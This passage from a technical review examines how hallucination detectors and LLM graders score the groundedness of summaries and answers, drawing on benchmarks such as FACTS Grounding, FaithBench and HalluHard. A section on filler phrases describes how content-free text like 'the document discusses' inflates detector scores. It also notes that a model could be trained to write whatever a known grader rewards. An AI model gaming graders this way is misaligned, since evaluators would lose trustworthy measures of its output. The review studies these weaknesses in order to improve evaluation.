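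QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some graders' scores changed more after these edits than after real corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a sentence was rephrased with a negation but kept its meaning. The GPT-4o-mini prompt did best, though it has a separate weakness when a source contradicts information the model learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the harmless edits, so a few may have introduced errors.

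For most of the detectors, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score as much as correcting it did. Simple averaging partly explains this. In the earlier SummaC example, adding a copied sentence with a score of 0.99 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence would still be there.

Phrases that contain no facts can raise a summary's score, though they should not. Ramprasad and Wallace tested "the document discusses", which they chose by looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, and a sentence they wrote asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction and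 often more than replacing a small model's summary with one from a larger model such as GPT-4. The scores given by GPT-4o-mini barely changed.

Ramprasad and Wallace also published hand-picked individual examples, which show what can happen but not what is typical. In the AlignScore example, the score for a one-sentence summary giving the UK release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, enough to change a fail to a pass at a cut-off of 0.5. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

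| Detector | Summary alone | Filler alone | Summary with filler | Average of summary and filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is what averaging would give. The main fault in those two examples is that the filler scores nearly the maximum, when it should not count as a claim about the source. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the increase is larger than averaging can explain.

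If a detector scores each sentence separately, using the lowest score instead of the average would stop filler from hiding a bad sentence. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a related rule, in which one confidently contradicted claim is enough to flag a response. Its detector beat methods with similar computing needs on three of four benchmarks. However, this rule may miss the year-long bridge repair, because the notice doesn't contradict it.

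### Whether the filler test is fair

One could object that developers didn't build these detectors to score sentence fragments or summaries whose text claims to be accurate. Any model can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data, and a detector that fails on them may still work well on ordinary summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present detectors as able to compare any summary with any document, so it isn't clear which inputs fall outside their intended range.

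The reply is persuasive for public leaderboards, since a developer who knows which detector does the grading could train a model to write whatever that detector rewards. Ramprasad and Wallace also found "The document discusses" in real summaries, and a model that habitually opens with it could gain an advantage without anyone intending it. The objection is stronger for the sentence in which a summary asserts its own accuracy, since few models would write that unprompted. The experiments also don't show that filler has changed any published ranking, and they did not include HHEM or the decision models of 2026.

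### Entailment scores on clinical-trial summaries

Detectors can also do poorly on text that nobody has manipulated. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trial records for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment model compared each sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the whole trial record. One annotator also rated 51 summaries from one to three on six aspects of faithfulness, such as numerical accuracy and the reporting of risks.

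The best of three entailment-based scores, the average probability of entailment, had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the overall human ratings. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong. The annotator rated unsupported claims as the most serious problem, with an average rating of 1.55, but the entailment score had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.058). With only 51 summaries, this figure is also imprecise, and a weak positive relationship remains possible.

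Williams argues that a plausible medical claim can get a normal entailment score if it doesn't contradict the record. But a claim the record doesn't mention is neutral, and a good entailment model should give it a low score. More likely, the model gave nearly everything a low score. The three language models' average scores were between 0.16 and 0.25, which left little room for unsupported claims to score lower than supported ones. Comparing single sentences with a whole record may have contributed, as Laban and colleagues found that some entailment models do much worse with long sources.

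The study's main result was that the average entailment score rose by 0.0125 when Williams gave the language models related research abstracts as background. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the score did not track unsupported claims, so the rise is not good evidence that the summaries written with this background contained fewer of them.

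## Language models as graders

A general language model can grade responses without special training. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the source, the response and instructions for judging it, and the model replies with a verdict. LLM graders are easy to set up, and they can explain their verdicts, which most trained detectors can't. But an LLM grader's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

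### One verdict or many

With the simplest prompt, the grader gives one verdict on the whole response. Jacovi and colleagues tried a version for FACTS Grounding in which the grader reads the request, the document and the response, then answers "Accurate" if the document supports the response and "Inaccurate" if the document contradicts it or can't be used to verify it.

A more demanding prompt asks for a label, a short reason and a quoted excerpt for each sentence. Jacovi and colleagues call theirs the JSON prompt, after the data format of the output. If the bridge summary were four separate sentences, a good grader might return this:

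| Sentence | Label | Excerpt from the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the repair in March. | supported | the sentence about the vote on 4 March |
| The work will cost £2.4 million. | contradictory | the sentence giving £2.1 million |
| The work will take a year. | unsupported | none |
| The work will start in summer. | supported or unsupported, depending on whether the grader treats the British summer as trivial knowledge | the sentence giving June, if supported |

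A program can then fail the response if any sentence is contradictory or unsupported. The excerpts also make the grader's work easier to check, since a text search will show whether each excerpt is in the source. However, the original bridge summary puts all four claims into one sentence, so together they would get only one label.

The prompt also defines what counts as ungrounded. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM graders, has a five-step scale from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". It treats an unsupported addition as unfaithful only if the task implies that the response must rely on the source. The year-long repair would therefore count against a summary of the notice, but perhaps not against an answer to a general question about the bridge.

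Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared listing and checking each claim in an answer with giving one overall verdict, using the same models and inputs and equally detailed instructions. In a test where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted a short reference text, four graders were 96 to 98 percent accurate when they checked each claim and 93 to 97 percent accurate when they gave an overall verdict. In another test, where the incomplete answers left out half of the reference, the overall verdict was better by 7 to 16 points, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what is missing.

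Zhang's first test is more relevant to groundedness alone, and its results slightly favour checking claims. But the test was easy because every supported answer was an exact copy of the reference. It also had no category for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, which are often the hardest to grade.

### Seven prompts in FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues tested their seven prompts on responses that humans had labelled. They give the number as 402, although their error rates fit 406 responses, of which 62 were ungrounded. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

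| Prompt | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 94 | 1 | 85 | 52 |
| SimpleQA template (named after a test of short factual answers) | 98 | 1 | 84 | 47 |
| Sentence verdicts, then a final verdict | 87 | 3 | 84 | 55 |
| A separate check of each span | 65 | 10 | 82 | 63 |
| JSON, milder wording | 53 | 12 | 82 | 67 |
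| JSON, strict wording (chosen) | 32 | 17 | 81 | 70 |
| JSON, with a second check | 18 | 39 | 64 | 58 |

With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o detected only one of the 62 ungrounded responses, but its accuracy was higher than with the chosen prompt.

Graders caught more ungrounded responses when the prompt was worded strictly. The chosen JSON prompt tells the grader to be "very strict" and to find an excerpt that fully entails the sentence. Compared with the milder version, it raised the share of ungrounded responses caught from 47 to 68 percent for GPT-4o, from 53 to 66 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 31 to 44 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. False alarms rose by 1 to 6 points.

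The second check was too strict. The grader sees only the sentence and the excerpt, and judges whether the excerpt entails the sentence. With this check, GPT-4o caught 82 percent of the ungrounded responses but also failed 39 percent of the grounded ones. A short excerpt probably often omits context that the sentence needs, such as the name of the bridge.

No prompt was best for every model. The strict JSON prompt had the highest macro-F1 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with it Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 35 percent of the grounded responses as ungrounded. Claude did best with a prompt that asked for a verdict on each sentence and then a final verdict, but GPT-4o labeled 87 percent of the ungrounded responses as grounded when given that prompt. An evaluator who changes the grader therefore needs to test the prompts again.

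Even these results probably overstate how well the models grade. Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts using the same responses on which they report its performance, which favours prompts that did well on those responses by chance. The sample also included only 62 ungrounded responses, so the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4o's 32 percent runs from about 22 to 45 percent.

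### The second version of FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Leaderboard* replaced the three graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the prompt. Its test set had 320 human-labelled responses. The published rates imply that 68 were ungrounded and 252 grounded, and the counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Grader | Prompt | Ungrounded caught | Grounded failed | F1, ungrounded class | Macro-F1 |
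|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | new | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | new | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | old | 23 of 68 | 19 of 252 | 41.8 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 | old | 19 of 68 | 18 of 252 | 36.2 | 61.8 |

The F1 scores of 46 and 50 on the ungrounded class are poor, since a grader that failed every response would score 35. GPT-5 failed 115 responses, of which only 46 (40 percent) were ungrounded according to the human labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 33 of 75 (44 percent). Because most of the responses each grader failed were labeled grounded, a failed verdict is a good reason to check a response but weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

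With the small change to the prompt, GPT-5 caught 68 percent of the ungrounded responses, up from 28 percent. Macro-F1 hides such differences. GPT-5 with the new prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old one have almost the same macro-F1, but GPT-5 caught twice as many ungrounded responses and raised more than three times as many false alarms.

The new graders are still better than the three they replaced, which had macro-F1 scores between 53 and 60 on the same 320 responses with the old prompt. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. But mislabelling would have to be very common to explain most of the 91 cases where GPT-5's verdict differed from the human label (it failed 69 responses labelled grounded and passed 22 labelled ungrounded).

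### Graders from 2026

Newer models' ratings can match people's much more closely, at least on short sources. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn lists of one to nine facts into sentences, then rated the sentences' faithfulness from 1 to 5. They compared several graders' ratings with their own using a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

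| Grader | Kappa, 540 responses used to tune the prompt | Kappa, 108 new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The researchers had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek agreed with them least and got much worse on new responses. Testing it only on the examples used to write the prompt would have hidden part of the problem. The results for the other three graders are encouraging, but checking a sentence against nine facts is much easier than checking a long answer against a 32,000-token document.

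Agreement on average scores is weaker evidence of a grader's reliability than agreement on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 gave an average groundedness score of 1.667 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the human average was 1.632. But the weighted kappa was only 0.40, so the two often disagreed about individual answers. A grader like this could estimate the chatbot's average score fairly well and still be unreliable for finding bad answers.

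Results from other kinds of grading may not carry over either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on three general benchmarks, none of them about groundedness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another. Some graders were also consistent but biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated its verdicts, but when it compared two responses, their order noticeably biased its choice. Repeatability alone is therefore a poor test of a grader, although FACTS Grounding avoids this particular bias by grading one response at a time.

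For answers based on retrieved documents, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that a basic LLM grader was competitive with specialised detectors, though all had much room to improve.

### Self-preference

A grader may favour its own responses. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23 percent higher on average than those of other models. The table shows the scores the three original graders gave one another, averaged over the public and private requests, before the eligibility check.

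| Responses written by | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 |

Claude scored its own responses about 4 points above the average for the other two models, and Gemini scored its own about 2 points above. GPT-4o showed no preference for its own. The average gap across the three graders is about 2 points, and real differences in quality between the models cancel out in that average.

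The graders differed much more in strictness. Gemini passed about 89 percent of these responses and GPT-4o about 74 percent. But a grader's strictness affects every model's score, so it distorts a comparison less than a preference for one competitor does. Self-preference matters most on a leaderboard where the graders, or other models from the same companies, also compete.

### When several graders help

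Using graders from different companies reduces the effect of this bias. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, each grader contributed a third of the score, so a preference of 3 points would have raised a model's score by only 1 point. The second version has two graders, from Google and OpenAI, so the same preference would add 1.5 points. If the preference extends to other models from the same company, Anthropic's and xAI's models would not benefit.

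Whether a panel is also more accurate than a single grader depends on how accurate its members are and how often they make the same errors. If three graders are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote will still be right only 80 percent of the time. If errors are independent but one grader is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, the vote will be right about 87 percent of the time, which is worse than the best grader alone.

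Tamber and colleagues found something similar with FaithJudge, their own grading method. A vote among Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80.7 percent on FaithBench, slightly above the 79.5 percent that GPT-4o, the best of the three, scored alone. When OpenAI's o3-mini-high was added, the panel scored 80.2 percent, well below the 84.0 percent that o3-mini-high scored alone. Voting sometimes helped with a different panel and other data. Tamber and colleagues use a single grader, partly to save money.

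Agreement within a panel can also mislead. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that models trained on similar data may agree for the same wrong reason. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the majority vote of six graders was wrong about 19 percent of the time.

A panel therefore makes most sense when the developers of the graders also have models in the ranking. Otherwise, an evaluator with human labels should use them to compare the best single grader with the panel before paying for several graders.

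### When the grader knows too much

A grader is supposed to compare the response with the source, but it has also learned facts in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether these facts interfere with the comparison, using Wikipedia articles and altered versions with a fact changed. For example, an altered article might date the first Moon landing to 1971. GPT-4o-mini scored a supported and an unsupported claim against each version.

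| Source | Supported claim | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claim scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 1969 (true) | 1971 (false) | 0.2% of cases |
| Altered article | 1971 (false) | 1969 (true) | about 3% of cases |

The grader put the claims in the wrong order roughly 15 times as often when the source contradicted what it had probably learned, whereas the two rates should be about the same if it relied only on the source. The average gap between supported and unsupported claims also shrank, so more claims could end up on the wrong side of a cut-off even when their order was right.

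The effect is real but fairly small, since GPT-4o-mini still ordered about 97 percent of the pairs correctly. The altered articles may also have kept traces of the original fact, which would give the true claim some support. But choosing between two opposite claims is easier than judging one claim alone, so the test may understate the problem.

A newer model might follow the source more closely, or its greater knowledge might interfere with its grading. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o favored its own knowledge in some cases when comparing answers, and suggests that the problem may be worse in stronger models such as GPT-5.2. This suggestion is based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, not on its performance as a grader. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had not systematically studied how graders handle such conflicts in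 question answering.

Kochelka and colleagues provide some evidence on 2026 models, using source facts that were true, invented or deliberately altered. Kimi K3 rated responses more generously than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points when the facts were true but only 0.16 when they were altered. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the 0.05 drop in faithfulness that Kimi measured for altered facts, so the apparent drop could come from the grader instead of the models being tested.

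With DeepSeek as the grader, the drop was 0.18 on the same responses. Researchers who had used only DeepSeek would probably have concluded that models are clearly less faithful to sources that contradict their knowledge. Memory may not explain the graders' bias, because neither Kimi nor DeepSeek reliably identified which facts had been altered.

The risk should be greatest for well-known subjects. The cost of an obscure bridge repair won't be in a grader's training data, but the grader may well accept a correct date that a model added from memory to its summary of a famous event. Tests built from Wikipedia or old news could therefore miss more true but unsupported claims than tests built from private documents.

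### Showing the grader annotated examples

In addition to instructions, FaithJudge gives the grader other responses to the same source, with the spans that human annotators marked as hallucinated and the label they gave each span. FaithBench suits this method because it has ten annotated summaries of each article. Tamber and colleagues tested the method by showing the grader nine of them and asking it to judge the tenth. The table compares FaithJudge's balanced accuracy, in percent, with that of the strict JSON prompt from FACTS Grounding.

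| Grader | FACTS prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 84.0 |

Every grader except the small Llama model improved by more than 10 points. With FaithJudge, o3-mini-high caught 322 of the 396 summaries labelled unwanted and passed 176 of the 203 labelled consistent. These figures exclude the benign and questionable summaries. The grader was much less reliable on those, flagging 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones.

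The examples probably help in two ways. Different models often make mistakes on the same passage, so an error marked in one summary may reveal the same error in another. The examples also show how strict the annotators were, for instance about ordinary inferences. With more examples, the grader caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. But the 84 percent measures agreement with these particular annotators, and a grader that learns their standards also learns their mistakes. Tamber and colleagues found some wrong labels in FaithBench.

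The main drawback of FaithJudge is that it needs annotated responses for every source. It can score a new model on the same 75 articles without further annotation, but it can't score a summary of a document that has no annotated responses. It therefore works much better for a fixed leaderboard than for checking answers about a company's own files. Even on a leaderboard, the examples may become less useful over time, because newer models may make mistakes that the annotated models did not.

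### Five graders and no expert labels

Many evaluators have no human labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, studied this problem using an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models to give feedback on students' decisions and had each respond to 200 invented scenarios. Five graders then each flagged the responses they judged to contain a hallucination, such as a patient detail that wasn't in the scenario. A lone flag is a flag on a response that no other grader flagged.

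| Grader | Flagged, Granite-4.1-8B's responses | Flagged, Qwen3-8B's responses | Lone flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 39 |

All five graders used the same prompts, yet the hallucination rate by response for Qwen3-8B ranged from 4.5 to 39 percent depending on the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol might be finding subtle errors that the others miss, or raising false alarms. A majority vote would discard all 39 flags that only GPT-6.1 Sol raised, which would be a mistake if it is the best grader on the panel.

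Some evidence suggests that Granite-4.2-30B flags too few responses. Qwen3-8B produced 35 responses that ran on until they hit the length limit, nearly all ending in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Claude flagged about half of these, and Granite-4.2-30B flagged two. Granite-4.2-30B also passed 79 of the 400 responses that at least two other graders flagged. But repeated or irrelevant text isn't always a hallucination, so these results don't establish the correct flagging rate.

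The wording of the criteria mattered here too. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged twice as many of Qwen3-8B's responses as Claude did, but gave them a higher average faithfulness score (0.87 against 0.81). Statements supported by established clinical knowledge were acceptable under the faithfulness prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

DeShong and colleagues found no grader that clearly favoured its own model family, but their test could easily have missed a small preference. For hallucination flags, the confidence interval for Qwen3.8-27B's bias extended about 7 points in either direction, so the test could have failed to detect a preference as large as the one in FACTS Grounding.

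No dental hygiene expert had graded the responses, so the researchers could not determine which grader was right. They plan to include the responses that only one grader flagged in a later review by experts, who will grade them without seeing the graders' scores.

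## Long sources, several sources and citations

Most of the graders described so far received the whole source at once. This works for a one-page notice, but is harder with a 300-page report or a question whose answer is spread over several documents. In those cases, a search step has to find the support for a claim before a grader can judge it. If the search misses the right passage, the grader can't distinguish a grounded claim from an invented one.

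### Cutting up the source and searching it

Suppose the council's decision about the bridge appears in a 300-page annual report that also covers other bridges. A typical method cuts the report into chunks of a few hundred words and scores how similar each chunk is to the claim. It gives the most similar chunks to a grader and combines the results. A grounded claim can fail at any of these steps:

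| Step | What the report contains | Grounded claim | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into chunks | A heading names the Mill Lane bridge, and a table on the next page gives the cost as £2.1 million. | The Mill Lane bridge repair will cost £2.1 million. | The name and the cost are in different chunks. |
| Retrieving evidence | "Works to the river crossing begin in June." | The bridge repair will start in June. | Chunks about other bridge repairs share more words with the claim. |
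| Combining support | Chapter 3 gives the cost of the bridge, and chapter 9 gives the lower cost of a new library. | The bridge repair will cost more than the library. | Neither chunk entails the claim alone. |

Overlapping chunks and repeated headings help with the first problem, and a second search in different words may solve the second. The third requires the grader to read several chunks together, which SummaC and AlignScore can't do.

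Small failure rates also compound when checking requires several passages. If a search finds any given passage 90 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, it will find both passages for a two-part claim 81 percent of the time, and all ten passages for a summary with ten grounded claims that each need one passage only 35 percent of the time.

Searching can also hide a contradiction. If chapter 2 gives an early estimate of £2.4 million and chapter 8 replaces it with £2.1 million, a grader given only chapter 2 will accept the outdated £2.4 million.

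*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with web searches. An older method called SAFE searches Google five times for each claim but reads only the short result snippets. It can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous. The HalluHard grader downloads full web pages and PDFs, and a language model decides after each search whether to search again, up to five times. The grader then keeps only the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, so it can still discard the passage with the needed evidence.

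To test the new grader, two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader agreed with the students' consensus on whether the cited source supported the claim 87.9 percent of the time, and SAFE agreed 81.8 percent of the time. The gap is only about seven claims, so it is weak evidence that reading full texts helps, though the reasoning for reading them is sound. The labelling took around ten hours because the students first had to understand the papers, which may be one reason human labels for long sources are scarce.

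### Correlations on papers and government reports

A grader with a large context window can read a long document without searching it, but may still overlook details. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports poor results for language models on long documents. It compares automated scores with human ratings on seven datasets, two of which contain long documents (scientific papers from arXiv and government reports). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, rated the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation with human judgements of −0.35 on the papers and 0.22 on the reports.

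Taken literally, −0.35 means that the grader tended to prefer the less faithful summaries, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. Each dataset covers 17 documents summarised by 12 models, or 204 summaries, and the correlations appear to compare only the 12 models' average scores. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and one common rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is calculated (if there are no ties) as:

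τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 66

Nearly all the published correlations for older metrics on these two datasets fit multiples of 1/66. Two random rankings of 12 models would have a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 roughly 95 percent of the time. Both of Llama's results are well within that range, and the paper marks neither as statistically significant.

The paper also gives a second set of results for Llama on the same datasets, and they are quite different. These are the correlations for accuracy:

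| Grader | arXiv papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first results | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second results | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Linkbricks-V6-32B | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Majority vote of the three models | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.70 | 0.21 |

SummaC-Conv did best on the papers, but Linkbricks, the largest of the three language models, did best on the reports. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that language models have fundamental limitations with documents averaging 27,000 words. The accuracy results for the reports don't fit this conclusion well, although the models did very badly on the reports when rating coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

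The documents are also probably much shorter than 27,000 words. The paper gives an average length of 105 words for summaries from XSum, a news dataset with single-sentence summaries. That is far too long for one sentence, so the lengths are probably in characters. If so, the long documents average about 4,500 words, and we can learn little from the results about truly long documents.

The prompt may also have lowered the correlations. It defines accuracy by asking whether the summary contains "the same information as the original document". A faithful summary of a long paper leaves out most of the paper, so a grader that took the question literally would give the summary a low score. The human experts instead judged whether each sentence was consistent with the source.

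### Summaries of whole books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about very long sources. The researchers had five language models summarise 26 recent books, split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and hired people who had already read the books to check the claims. The annotators judged about 90 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims to be faithful, compared with about 78 percent for GPT-4 and 70 percent for the open model Mixtral.

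Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or a character's state, and disproving them usually took indirect reasoning. For example, a summary might claim that a woman leaves home because she no longer trusts her brother. To reject this, a reader may have to infer her motives from several chapters, none of which mentions trust. A search for passages similar to the claim could easily miss those chapters.

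Kim and colleagues also tested language models as graders, giving them either retrieved passages or the entire book. None of the graders' judgments correlated strongly with the annotators', and the graders were especially poor at detecting unfaithful claims. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the study has far more human labels for long sources than *LLM-ReSum*, and its annotators knew the books. Kim and colleagues also found that summaries gave too much weight to the ends of books, a fault that checking claims one at a time wouldn't reveal.

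### Three ways an answer from retrieved passages can go wrong

Many systems search a collection of documents and then have a language model answer from the passages they find, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer can be wrong because the system retrieved the wrong passage, because the answer departs from the passage, or because the passage itself is wrong. Suppose a user asks what the bridge repair will cost, and the correct figure is £2.1 million:

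| Failure | Passage retrieved | Answer | Groundedness verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | An old council paper: "The repair will cost £1.8 million." | £1.8 million | Grounded |
| Answer departs from the passage | The current notice: "The repair will cost £2.1 million." | £2.4 million | Ungrounded |
| Passage is wrong | A newspaper misprint: "The repair will cost £21 million." | £21 million | Grounded |

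A groundedness score reliably detects only where an answer departs from the passage. An evaluator can find retrieval failures only by knowing which passages contain the answer, and errors in the passages only by checking them against other sources.

A retrieval failure sometimes lowers the groundedness score. If a user asks how much a bridge cost to build and the search returns only a history of the bridge without the cost, the model may supply the figure from memory. The grader will mark the answer as ungrounded even if the figure is right, and the developer may then try to fix the model when the problem is in the search. If the model instead replies that it can't find the cost, the answer is grounded but doesn't give the user the figure.

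Sources may also disagree. If the system retrieves both the current notice and the misprinted newspaper story, one source supports £2.1 million and the other contradicts it. A grader that looks for the best match will accept either price, while one that fails any contradicted claim will reject both. The best answer would give both figures and explain which source is more reliable, but neither rule rewards this.

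### Citation precision and recall

Citations show a reader where to look, which makes an answer from many sources much easier to check. A grader can also check whether the cited passages support a statement instead of searching every source. The usual measures come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023).

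Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the remaining citations still support it.

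For example, suppose passage A is the bridge notice, passage B is a list of the council's other projects this year, all costing under £2 million, and passage C is a history of the bridge. An answer makes four statements:

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the repair in March. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| The repair is the council's most expensive project this year. | A, B, C | 1 | 2 of 3 |
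| The work will take a year. | A | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| The repair will cost £2.1 million. | none | 0 | none to count |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50 percent, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. A and B both count for the second statement because it needs both, while C adds no support. The last statement is grounded in the notice but has a recall of 0 because it has no citation, so low citation recall doesn't always mean that a model invented something.

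The definitions give no credit for partial support. If the answer had cited only A for the second statement, both recall and precision for that statement would be 0, even though A supplies half of the evidence. ALCE uses an entailment model to judge support, so the model's mistakes affect both scores. On a set of open-ended questions, Gao and colleagues found that answers from even the best models of 2023 lacked complete citation support about half the time.

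### Citations that don't exist and citations that don't support the claim

ALCE gives models a fixed set of passages to cite. When a model can cite anything, it may invent a reference or cite a real work that doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of a model citing the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires the test's questions to have answers that don't change over time.

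The HalluHard benchmark measures both failures. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model is told to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside coding, the grader samples up to five claims from each answer and checks whether the reference is right and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. For coding, a response counts as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import, or function.

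To save money, Fan and colleagues scored each model on 500 of the 950 questions. The paper's February 2026 results for the two models tested both with and without web search were as follows, in percent:

| Subject (unit) | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research (claims) | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
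| Medical guidelines (claims) | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding (responses) | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of the configurations tested, at 30.2 percent. That average combines rates by claim with a rate by response, so it is not a share of either claims or responses. Search didn't help everywhere, as GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal cases and Claude's rose on coding. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these rates may not hold for them.

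HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong reference as hallucinated, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's claims are false. The grader also samples only claims that come with a reference, so a true statement without a citation has no effect on the rate, though it would lower ALCE's recall.

For research questions, the paper reports the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, in percent of claims:

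| Model | Reference fails | Content unsupported | Either | Reference passes but content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |

With search, both models gave far fewer bad references. The share of claims citing a real work that didn't support them halved for Claude but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. These errors are harder for a reader to catch than citations of nonexistent works, because the reader has to read the cited paper rather than just search for its title.

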